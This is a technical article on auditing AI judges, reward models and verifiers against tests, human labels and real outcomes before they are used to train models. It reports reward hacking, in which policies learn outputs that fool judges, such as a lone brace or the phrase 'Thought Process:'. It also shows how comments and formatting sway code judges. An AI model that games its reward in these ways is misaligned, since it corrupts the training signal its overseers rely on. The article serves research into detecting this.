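# Auditing AI judges and reward models as training targets against tests, human judgments and real outcomes

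## Synthetic feedback and why it needs an audit before training

Synthetic feedback is any score, label or preference that a model produces and that developers use to train a model. Most of the work discussed here concerns reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a language model, called the policy, writes answers, receives a reward for each one, and becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. Ordinary software can supply the reward for a sum or a short program, but mostly not for a proof or a medical explanation, and people cannot score answers fast enough. Each of the small experimental runs in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) needed 76,800 scores. Developers therefore use a second model to score the answers, and any mistakes in its scores also train the policy. An audit measures those mistakes against an independent source of labels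 before the run starts.

### Three kinds of model-made score

An LLM judge is a language model that developers prompt or train to grade outputs. In *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026), Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, receives the prompt, the output and a reference answer and returns a score from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used a simpler judge that receives a math problem and a proposed solution, with no reference answer, and answers Yes or No to whether the final answer is correct. The reward depends on how much more probable Yes is than No. Without a reference answer, such a judge scores how plausible a solution looks, which may not match whether it is correct.

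A reward model returns a numerical score directly. To train one, developers collect pairs of outputs for the same prompt, have people pick the better output in each pair, and fit the model's scores to those choices. The fit usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) explains. Under this model, the probability that output a beats output b is σ(R(a) − R(b)), where R is the score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Equal scores give each output a 50% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring output a chance of about 88%. The pairs normally come from the policy before reinforcement learning, so the reward model's scores for later outputs are to some degree extrapolations.

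A learned verifier is a model fine-tuned solely to accept or reject answers, often by comparing them with a reference. This training doesn't guarantee that it will reject bad answers. Lyu and colleagues submitted fourteen kinds of worthless text as answers to 471 math problems. xVerify-0.5B-I accepted each kind on at most 0.4% of the problems, but R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B accepted a single opening brace ("{") on 63%.

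Each of these scores serves as a proxy reward, the number that training maximizes in place of the true reward, which nobody can compute for every output.

### From a score to an update

Much of the recent evidence comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper and later used for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For each prompt the policy writes a group of outputs. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a collection of published training recipes, gives 16 per question for DeepSeek-R1 and eight for a variant named Dr. GRPO. The verifier assigns each output a reward r, and the training code computes the group-relative advantage

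A = (r − mean) / std,

where mean and std are the average and the standard deviation of the rewards in that group. The update then changes the policy's parameters so that outputs with a positive advantage become more probable and outputs with a negative one less probable, in proportion to A. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an output gets the same advantage, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, so the sound steps of a solution and its one faulty step rise or fall together.

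For example, in one grade-school problem from Wang's runs, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter, and the policy had to find the total. It correctly worked out 8 for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but then added 5 + 8 + 28 to get 31 instead of 41. The judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, accepted the answer.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the reward is either 1 or 0, that the policy has written eight wrong outputs to this problem, and that the judge accepts only this one. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.354. The accepted answer gets an advantage of 0.875/0.354 = 2.47, and each of the other seven gets −0.125/0.354 = −0.35. (These figures use the sample standard deviation. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the convention affects the estimate, and with the population formula the values are 2.65 and −0.38.) Nothing in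 the calculation depends on whether the accepted answer is right. It depends on how many others in the group the judge accepts:

| Accepted outputs out of 8 | Advantage of each accepted output | Advantage of each rejected output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |

The same addition error gets an advantage more than four times as large when it is the only accepted output as when the judge also accepts five correct ones. Wrongly accepted outputs therefore affect training most on hard prompts, where correct answers are scarce. Lyu and colleagues saw this in their runs. Their vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the outputs on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones, so an accepted exploit got about 2.6 times the advantage on the hard problems. Exploitation set in only on the hard problems, though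 the two sets of problems also differed in their source.

The last row of the table shows the opposite mistake, where the judge rejects one of eight correct answers and that answer gets an advantage of −2.47. When all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect. Some recipes skip the division by the standard deviation, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a setting that turns it off. A lone accepted answer then gets 0.875 and each of six accepted answers gets 0.25, so the imbalance shrinks but does not go away.

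### Errors in two directions

| | The output is good | The output is bad |
|---|---|---|
| **The verifier accepts it** | True positive: training reinforces good work | False positive: training reinforces the flaw |
| **The verifier rejects it** | False negative: training discourages good work | True negative: training discourages the flaw |

The false-positive rate is the share of bad outputs that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of good outputs that it rejects. When the policy is weak, the share of rewarded outputs that are bad can be much larger than either rate. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 outputs are good and that both error rates are 10%. The verifier accepts 180 good outputs and 80 bad ones, so 31% of the outputs it rewards are bad, even though it judges 90% of all outputs correctly. Actual error rates can be much higher. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and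 Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a language-model verifier with a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2% on a standard set of math problems.

Reward hacking is a change in this table over time in which the proxy reward rises while performance on the intended task falls or stalls. With a verifier that only accepts or rejects, a growing share of the policy's outputs falls in the top right cell. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the true reward plus a bias term plus random noise. Noise tends to average out over many outputs but bias does not, and hacking occurs when training increases the bias term rather than the true reward. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, about 94% of the policy's outputs turned into the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge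 accepted as a correct answer.

The damage from false negatives is harder to notice. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and an abstention 0.5. Among the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state such as Yugoslavia. Llama-3.1-8B answered twelve of these correctly, but a judge set to a strict threshold rejected eleven of the twelve. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the 187 former-state capitals that it could name before training, none of which had appeared in the training questions. It still gave 94% of the refused capitals correctly when the experimenters blocked the words "I don't know". Overall accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal the loss. At a more lenient threshold,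 changing only the twelve verdicts by hand, from all accepted to all rejected, raised the share of refused capitals from 5% to 90%.

### Why a sound evaluation tool can be an unsound target

A team that wants to compare finished models with an LLM judge can validate the judge by having it and people label the same outputs, then reporting how often they agree. This is reasonable as long as the outputs stay similar in kind, because a judge that is wrong on 5% of them this month will be wrong on about 5% next month. Training, however, shifts the outputs toward whatever the judge overrates, because each error the judge rewards makes similar errors more frequent at the next step.

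Wang trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school math, with a group size of eight, against judges that stayed fixed. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers. By steps 101 to 150, it accepted 47%. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the rate rose from 27% to 86%. On 200 held-out problems, the accuracy of the smaller policy trained against the 3-billion-parameter judge fell from 33% to 25%, while the share of the same answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%.

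In a control run with correct labels as the reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy rose by about 5 points, so the judge was the reason that policy made no progress when trained on the judge's rewards. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy showed no detectable gain even with correct labels, which may be due to the short training recipe.

An error can be so rare that training never finds it. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, only 19 of 174,760 outputs from the unmodified policy matched any of the fourteen worthless patterns, and control runs started from that policy showed no exploitation within 300 steps. But when the experimenters first fine-tuned the policy on data in which two of the patterns made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, exploitation followed in all six runs. A good validation score did not rule out exploitation either. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with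 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, add two reasons to distrust a reward model's benchmark score. First, benchmarks often use outputs that differ from the policy's own, but during training the reward model scores only the policy's outputs. Second, accuracy measures only whether the reward model ranks two outputs correctly, not how far apart it scores them. Razin and colleagues prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the policy is likely to write.

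Not every error grows this way. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random mistakes, which the policy cannot learn to trigger, mostly slow learning down. In one study they review, a 7-billion-parameter model whose rewards were wrong on 40% of the questions still reached 72% on a math benchmark, against 76% with clean rewards. Another model collapsed at a 30% error rate, so this tolerance is unreliable. An audit has to establish what kind of errors a judge makes as well as how many. It needs labels from outside the judge, because the training records contain the same reward for an accepted wrong answer as for an accepted right one.

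### What to compare the scores with

The reference is the outside source of labels. It can be one of three kinds, and a single coding task could use all three. Suppose a policy has to repair a hotel booking system that sometimes sells the same room twice, and a judge scores its patch 0.9 out of 1.

An executable check runs the patched code on test cases, such as two overlapping bookings, the second of which must fail. For a human judgment, an experienced programmer reads the patch and decides whether it should go into the code base. A real task outcome is whether double bookings stop in the month after the hotel installs the patch, and whether anything else breaks.

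Tests, human judgments and real outcomes can each be wrong about the patch. The tests may omit the one sequence of bookings that still fails, or reject a sound repair because its error message differs from the expected wording. The programmer may overlook the same sequence or object to the style. Large sets of human labels also contain errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a figure of about 20% for wrong labels in PRM800K, a collection of human ratings of individual steps in math solutions. At the hotel, a faulty patch may go unnoticed during a quiet month because nobody tries to book the same room twice.

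Errors in the reference labels can be counted as the judge's errors. Lyu and colleagues checked their answer-matching program by hand on 200 outputs. It agreed with the hand labels on 195, and the other five were correct answers that lacked the expected formatting. A judge that accepted those five would have seemed too lenient. Wang examined 300 answers that the judges had accepted and the reference had marked wrong, and found that the program that extracts the final answer had made an error in 17 of them. Twelve of the 17 came from a single pairing of policy and judge, enough to affect the comparison between two policies. On a scale where 0 is the judge's initial false-positive rate and 1 means that it accepts every wrong answer, the 7-billion-parameter judge had reached 0.41 with the larger policy and 0.37 with the smaller. After Wang corrected the labels, the difference was zero.

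## Comparing scores with executable checks

Executable checks require the least human work of any audit reference, because a program can label thousands of outputs without anyone reading them. The judge and the program score the same outputs, and the auditor counts how often they disagree and in which direction. The program also makes errors, and in some widely used collections of tasks they are common enough to change the audit's result.

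### How the comparison works

The auditor starts with tasks that a program can score and that resemble those in the planned training run. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 1,055 competition problems from LiveCodeBench, which supplies unit tests for each problem. Each test runs the code on one input and compares the result with the expected one. Strong models of the time, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote several solutions to each problem. A solution counted as good if it passed every test and bad otherwise. Jiang and colleagues dropped problems with only good or only bad solutions and paired one good solution with one bad one for each of the rest. Similar pairs for two other tasks, repairing faulty code and writing unit tests, brought the total to 5,352.

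The auditor then hides the checking program and its results from the judge, because a judge that saw the results could repeat them, and its agreement with the tests would not show how well it judges tasks without tests. In *CodeJudgeBench*, the judge receives a problem and two solutions and has to pick the correct one. It judges each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, so a judge that always picks the first solution scores 50%.

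The rest of the set-up should match the planned run. If the judge will receive a reference answer in training, the audit should supply one. If it will score each output separately, as GRPO normally requires, the audit should test it that way, because accuracy at picking the better of two outputs is a poor substitute. When ten judges in *CodeJudgeBench* scored each solution separately from 1 to 5, between 37% and 60% of the pairs ended in a tie, which in training would not reward the good solution over the bad one. Qwen3-14B ranked 45.5% of the pairs correctly and 7.6% wrongly, and tied the remaining 46.9%.

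Last, the auditor tabulates the two sets of verdicts, after choosing a threshold if the judge returns numbers. From the table, the auditor calculates the false-positive and false-negative rates, precision (the share of accepted outputs that are good) and recall (the share of good outputs that the judge accepts).

Researchers can also make this comparison during training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) used two judges, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, to train separate 8-billion-parameter policies to write short Python programs, and also ran unit tests on those programs. The smaller judge had slightly higher recall but lower precision. Gupta and Joshi report that its policy did worse, with a best reward of 0.704 against 0.871 for the other. Each judge was used in only one run, and the difference in precision may partly reflect the policies, since a weaker policy produces more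 bad programs for its judge to accept.

### What a pass leaves unchecked

An answer checker extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with a stored one. It ignores the working, so a solution whose two mistakes cancel out gets the same label as a sound one. A judge that rejects the flawed solution because of its reasoning will look too strict in the audit.

Unit tests check only the inputs included in the tests. They rarely measure whether code is readable or secure, and maintainers sometimes reject patches that pass every test.

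Formal proofs come closest to certainty. In a language such as Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step, so a proof that passes establishes the formal statement. But someone has to translate the original problem into that statement, and the kernel cannot detect a wrong translation. Suppose the translation accidentally assumes that some natural number is below zero. No such number exists, so the statement is trivially true and a one-line proof passes. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks that reported 4,833 defects and proved 398 of them mechanically. They ranged from such empty statements to statements that no proof can establish. In another study they review, a system automatically translated answers into formal statements before proving them, and its precision was 84.5%.

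### Which way the checks err

When answer checkers make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers on solutions by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. All three had precision above 99%, but on Skywork-OR1, a collection of hard problems, recall fell to 0.78, meaning that 22% of correct answers failed. The paper attributes the drop to complex problems that only advanced models can solve, so a checker that worked for a small policy may become less reliable as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi, citing the same paper, report recall of only 0.35 to 0.58 on general-science questions.

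*TinyV* (2025) found that checkers most often reject correct answers because of differences in language, formatting and notation, with language the most common cause. According to Gupta and Joshi, its audit covered 226,000 rejected answers, of which 38.5% were correct. They also cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used math checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. One checker in that audit also wrongly accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger.

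These percentages are easy to misread because they have different denominators. The 22% is a share of correct answers, and the 38.5% is a share of rejected ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) instead reports errors as a share of all answers. Its rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 of the 500 answers (10.4%) that a 7-billion-parameter model gave to the MATH-500 problems, and wrongly accepted none. For example, it rejected 0.028672 when the expected answer was 448/15625, which is the same number. On the same benchmark, a language-model verifier wrongly rejected 81 answers and wrongly accepted 168, including one with an empty answer box.

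Gupta and Joshi report error rates of 16.2% and 33.6% for a language-model verifier, based on these 81 correct answers it rejected and 168 wrong answers it accepted. Those percentages are shares of all 500 answers, so the actual false-negative and false-positive rates must be higher. At least 81 answers were correct, so at most 419 were wrong, and the false-positive rate was at least 168/419, or 40%. Similarly, at least 168 answers were wrong, so at most 332 were correct, and the false-negative rate was at least 81/332, or 24%. If half of the answers were correct, the false-positive rate was 67% and the false-negative rate was 32%.

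Sparse tests err in the other direction and accept wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that pass rates on HumanEval, a small programming benchmark, fell by as much as 28.9% when a team expanded its tests 80-fold. They also cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, in which an automated search found an incorrect patch that passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled tasks. An ordinary policy would submit such patches less often than a targeted search finds them. Adding tests is risky because new tests can reject correct code. In the same audit, 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to close the gaps were defective and rejected even the reference solution.

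### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports from twelve open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and its patch must pass a set of tests, including those written for the original fix. Three engineers reviewed each task before release.

In June 2025 that review seemed to have worked. Writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) estimated in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. They had inspected 40 of the tasks that none of the five best systems could solve, found 14 invalid, and extrapolated to the whole set. They said they had made their criteria deliberately strict so that the estimate would be an upper bound.

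OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported many more flaws. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and they found material flaws in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, only a particular implementation could pass the tests. One test imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentioned, so a correct repair with a different function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour missing from the task description. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a patch that repaired three.

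The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark if all the others are sound, which is still well above Epoch's range. The two teams chose their hard tasks differently, but that alone may not explain the disagreement, because the share of inspected tasks they found invalid also differed (35% for Epoch and 59% for OpenAI). OpenAI's count is more convincing because more reviewers checked each task. Neither team looked for lenient tests among the tasks that models solve easily, so both estimates mostly concern correct patches that fail the tests.

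A pass can also mislead. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of these tasks, the tests required a parameter that the description did not mention. The written reasoning for that task contained details from the project's release notes, which the model had presumably seen in training.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a separate review by five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. The engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%.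 Nobody reviewed the tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts miss any broken tasks among them. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reports its author's own audit of the full set, which found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. This lower figure leaves out tasks whose tests are too lenient.

When an overly strict test rejects a correct patch, an audit against that test counts a judge that accepts the patch as wrong. On a benchmark where the tests for 16% of the tasks reject correct patches, a flawless judge could appear wrong on up to 16% of the tasks.

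### An experiment with leaky tests as rewards

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured what happens when a policy trains on tests that accept wrong programs. The design resembles an audit of a judge, with a small set of tests in place of the judge and a larger set as the reference. The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. The EvalPlus project generated a larger set, MBPP+, with about 105 tests per task. Zhang preregistered the main analyses, writing down the design and criteria before collecting the data.

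Before training, Zhang drew 16 solutions to each task from the policy, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, and ran the original and extra tests on them. A task's leakiness is the share of solutions passing the original tests that fail the extra ones. If eight solutions pass the original tests and two of those fail the extra tests, the leakiness is 25%. Leakiness was 15.30% across all tasks combined.

Zhang then trained the policy with GRPO on 250 tasks for 400 steps. The two arms of the experiment differed only in whether a program earned the reward by passing the original tests or the extra tests alone. Each arm had five runs with different random seeds. The final comparison used the extra tests to score both arms on 292 tasks outside the training set, 128 from MBPP and 164 from an extended version of HumanEval.

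The 16 samples predicted well which tasks would produce wrong rewards. Across 216 tasks, leakiness before training had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests (1 would mean identical rankings). Controlling for difficulty barely changed the correlation (0.79). On the 77 training tasks that the audit had flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Repairing the tests of the 18 worst tasks would remove about half of the apparent false positives.

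A clean result for a single task was less reliable. On a hard task, perhaps one to four of the 16 solutions pass the original tests, too few to rule out a leak. Programs written during training later exposed leaks in 74 tasks that the audit had marked clean.

A correct program can fail the extra tests, because those tests have faults too. Zhang classified all 2,821 apparent false positives from the Qwen runs under written rules with human adjudication, and confirmed 1,342 (47.57%, 95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%) as wrong code. Most of the rest had other explanations, such as extra tests that rejected correct programs or used inputs the exercise did not allow. The confirmed share was 68.84% under the first version of the rules and fell as the adjudicator recognised more such cases. This analysis was exploratory and not part of the preregistered core, but it means that the extra tests, which were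 built to correct another test suite, were wrong or did not prove a bug in about half of the disagreements.

The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. On tasks outside the training set, the policy trained on the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher than the other policy, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The preregistered test gave an upper bound of 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. Both policies scored about 2 points higher than the untrained model, so failed training does not explain the small gap.

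The way advantages are calculated helps explain why so little damage followed: a wrong program that passes gets no more advantage than a correct one in the same group. Wrong programs got all the positive advantage in only 11.9% of the groups where any program passed. Their share of the rewards also stayed flat during training, and the untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that the tests selected existing errors and that the policy did not learn to exploit the leaks.

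Two other small models gave similar results for the location of the false positives:

| | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | deepseek-coder-1.3b | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between the audit and wrongly rewarded programs | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Gap between flagged and clean tasks in the share of rewarded programs that fail the extra tests | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| Apparent false positives confirmed as wrong code | 47.57% | 45.37% | 62.78% |

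The audit did not predict which tasks the policies would do worse on. On leaky tasks outside the training set, the Qwen policy trained on the original tests did 1.60 points worse than its counterpart, but the DeepSeek policy did 1.39 points better. The DeepSeek and Llama models showed no growth in exploitation in 800-step runs, though the test for Llama was too weak to rule out a moderate increase.

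These results cover models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short exercises, and the comparison that included Qwen ran for 400 steps. With five runs per arm, the experiment could not reliably detect a real difference of about 0.2 to 1.5 points. A larger policy, or one that can find a leak it had not already hit by accident, could behave differently.

### Edits that should not change a verdict

Tests can also help catch a judge's errors when the right label is unknown. Renaming a variable or rewriting a comment doesn't change a program's behaviour, and rerunning the tests confirms this. If the judge accepts one version and rejects the other, one verdict must be wrong.

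In *CodeJudgeBench*, the accuracy of some judges differed by up to 14% depending on whether the good solution came first or second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to prefer the second solution on all three tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro changed least. For the conference version, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also altered the code, and all the models they tested were sensitive to variable names and misleading comments.

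The judges' accuracy also depended on which model wrote the code. QwQ-32B was much better at judging programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet than programs by the two Gemini models, but RM-R1-32B did better on those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models' errors are harder to spot, so Jiang and colleagues standardised the scores for each coding model. The ranking of the judges still changed from one coding model to the next, which suggests that style or formatting influences verdicts on correctness.

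*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon et al., 2026) defined six kinds of superficial bias and tested judges in five programming languages. Every judge was susceptible, and the biases raised some scores and lowered others. The judges remained vulnerable even when prompted to write test cases before scoring. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from earlier studies, in which code judges' verdicts depended on the choice of model, the task format and the wording of the prompt.

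In training, the policy chooses the comments and variable names, so if a judge gives higher scores to code with reassuring comments, the policy can increase its reward without writing better code.

### From checkable to uncheckable tasks

Auditors can compare scores with executable checks on math problems with a definite answer, programs, formal proofs, and agent tasks that leave a result a script can inspect, such as a database record. But where a check is reliable and easy to run, developers can use it as the reward, so they need a judge mainly for work that no program can score. A central question is therefore whether accuracy on checkable tasks carries over to that work, and the evidence on this is indirect.

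Accuracy does not always carry over even between related coding tasks. These are the percentages of pairs that four judges in *CodeJudgeBench* decided correctly:

| Judge | Code generation | Code repair | Unit test generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 72.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.4 | 73.6 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2 | 71.5 | 54.1 |

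An auditor who tested only code generation would find almost no difference among the last three, but on unit tests one is right three times out of four and another is close to chance.

Changing the policy, the model whose output is judged, can affect a judge's accuracy as much as changing the task. In an exploratory follow-up, Zhang had DeepSeek-V4-Pro judge programs that passed the original MBPP tests, without running them. The probability that it scored a correct program above an incorrect one was about 0.89 for programs by the small Qwen model, but 0.62 for programs it had written itself (guessing would give 0.5). A second judge, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, did about as badly on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programs, so the drop is probably due to a stronger model's errors being harder to recognise, rather than to a judge favouring its own work. The experiment involved two main judges and one benchmark. Gupta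 and Joshi cite a similar pattern for a verifier that works without reference answers, which rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one.

*CodeJudgeBench* prompts general-purpose judges to solve the problem first and then compare the solutions with their own. Their success may therefore depend on their ability to solve the problem. Judges can't make the same comparison for an essay or a piece of medical advice, because neither has a single solution.

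Tasks without an executable check also introduce a kind of error that comparison with a program does not measure. Judges on such tasks often apply a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet, and they can apply a poor rubric correctly. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of medical answers in which a strong judge did not become more likely to credit criteria wrongly during training. On 78.4% of the prompts, however, judges without the rubric preferred the model's answers from before training.

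Good results on checkable tasks are therefore only weak evidence that a judge can be trusted elsewhere, but bad results are fairly strong evidence that it can't. An auditor can estimate how much accuracy will drop on other tasks by choosing the judge and its prompt on one checkable domain and testing them on another, though the drop may be larger on uncheckable work. The auditor can also swap the order of two answers, or reword one without changing its meaning, and see whether the verdict changes. These tests don't need a reference answer, so they work on essays too. They reveal inconsistent verdicts but miss errors that a judge makes consistently, and the auditor needs people to label the outputs to find those.

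## Comparing scores with human judgments

When no program can score the work, human labels can expose a judge's consistent errors, such as rewarding a confident tone. But human raters also make mistakes and disagree with each other, so the auditor has to measure their reliability as well as the judge's.

### Setting up the comparison

The auditor first decides who should rate the responses. Crowd workers can say whether a restaurant review is positive, but checking a medical answer takes a clinician. Users know best what they wanted, but each usually gives only one verdict and no reason. On Chatbot Arena, for example, visitors enter a prompt, read replies from two models and pick the better reply.

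Raters should not know which model wrote an output or what score the judge gave it. Someone who sees 0.9 next to an answer may check it less carefully for mistakes, which would raise agreement without making the judge any better. When raters compare two outputs, the auditor also randomises which comes first.

The raters and the judge need the same question and the same materials. If clinicians decide whether an answer is safe while the judge scores how helpful it is, some of their disagreements will come from the difference between the questions. The question also affects how often people agree with each other. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) collected ten datasets with several annotators each. Annotators gave the same label 86% of the time when marking the sentiment of restaurant reviews, 66% when choosing the better of two chatbot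 conversations, and 33% when sorting pairs of words into 16 types of relationship.

An auditor can calculate how often the judge agrees with people using one human label per output. To know whether that agreement rate is good, the auditor also needs several people, ideally at least three, to rate the same outputs.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It can be high even when one of them ignores the items, because two raters who both accept nearly everything will mostly agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

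κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of items on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each handed out labels at random in the same proportions. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

Suppose clinicians accept 90 of a medical chatbot's 100 answers and a judge accepts 92:

| | Clinicians accept | Clinicians reject |
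|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepts** | 86 | 6 |
| **Judge rejects** | 4 | 4 |

They agree on 90 answers, so p_o is 0.90. By chance, both would accept 0.92 × 0.90 = 82.8% of the answers and both would reject 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.8%, so p_e is 0.836. Kappa is therefore 0.064/0.164 = 0.39. A judge that accepted all 100 answers would also agree with the clinicians 90% of the time, but its κ would be 0. The agreement rate also doesn't show that the first judge accepted six of the ten answers that the clinicians rejected.

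Percent agreement also depends on the mix of good and bad answers. If the judge kept the same error rates on 50 good and 50 bad answers, it would agree with the clinicians on only 68% of them, but κ would change little, to 0.36.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, calculated percent agreement and κ for 21 judges from nine providers, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They collected about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. On MT-Bench, where experts had compared pairs of chatbot conversations, the judges matched 79% to 85% of the human verdicts, but κ was only 0.38 to 0.51. For every judge, κ was 33 to 41 points below percent agreement.

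Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, which can explain only part of it. MT-Bench has three labels: first answer better, second answer better, and tie. If chance agreement is one third, as they assume, 85% agreement gives a κ of (0.85 − 0.33)/0.67 = 0.78, but they report about 0.48. The two measures probably cover different items. Percent agreement leaves out comparisons that people labelled ties, while κ seems to include them. If so, a κ of 0.48 means the judge and the experts agreed on about 65% of the whole set.

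RewardBench, another of the three benchmarks, has no ties. Its gaps of 6 to 21 points are close to the 4 to 17 points expected from chance correction alone. An auditor should therefore report the number of ties and how they were counted. Dropping ties makes the judge look better, but in training the judge must still score outputs that people consider equally good.

The judges' ranking also depended on what the labels measured, and a judge that matches people's preferences may still be poor at recognising correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, which records preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, which records whether answers are objectively correct. The κ values of all 21 judges fell within 14 points on MT-Bench but were spread over 60 points on JudgeBench.

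Running a judge again on the same pairs is no substitute for human labels, because a biased judge can still be consistent. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when rerun (its reliability was 0.992 out of 1), yet it favoured answers in one position so strongly that they won about 69% of the time.

These results come from English text and a single prompt template. Norman and colleagues also turned off or restricted the reasoning that several of the models normally do before answering, so these models might do better in a training run that allows full reasoning.

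### How well people agree with each other

A κ of 0.5 may be a poor result on one task and close to the best possible on another, because errors in the human labels limit how high any judge can score. Suppose that a task has two labels, that a rater is right with probability a and the judge with probability j, and that their errors are independent. They agree with probability

aj + (1 − a)(1 − j).

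If raters are right 90% of the time, two of them agree on 82% of the items. A perfect judge agrees with one rater on 90% and with the majority of three raters on 97%. The perfect judge's agreement rate is called the noise ceiling, and a judge can exceed it only by making the same mistakes as the raters.

Auditors rarely know how often raters are right, so they use agreement between raters as an approximate ceiling on how often a judge can agree with a rater. This ceiling is somewhat too low because, as the example shows, a perfect judge agrees with a rater more often than two raters agree with each other.

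*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compares how well judges agree with people and how well people agree with each other on two datasets. On PandaLM, which contains pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, people reached a κ of 0.920 with each other, while the best judge reached 0.753 with people, so that judge clearly has room to improve. On 200 answers to technical questions, graded on three levels, the best judge reached 0.620 but people only 0.562. The labels in this second set are too noisy to show whether the remaining disagreements are the judge's errors. More raters per answer would make the labels more reliable, if the raters understand the question in the same way.

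### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

Calderon and colleagues' alternative annotator test is a statistical test for comparing an AI judge with human annotators. It holds out one annotator at a time and checks whether the AI's judgments or that person's are closer to those of the remaining annotators.

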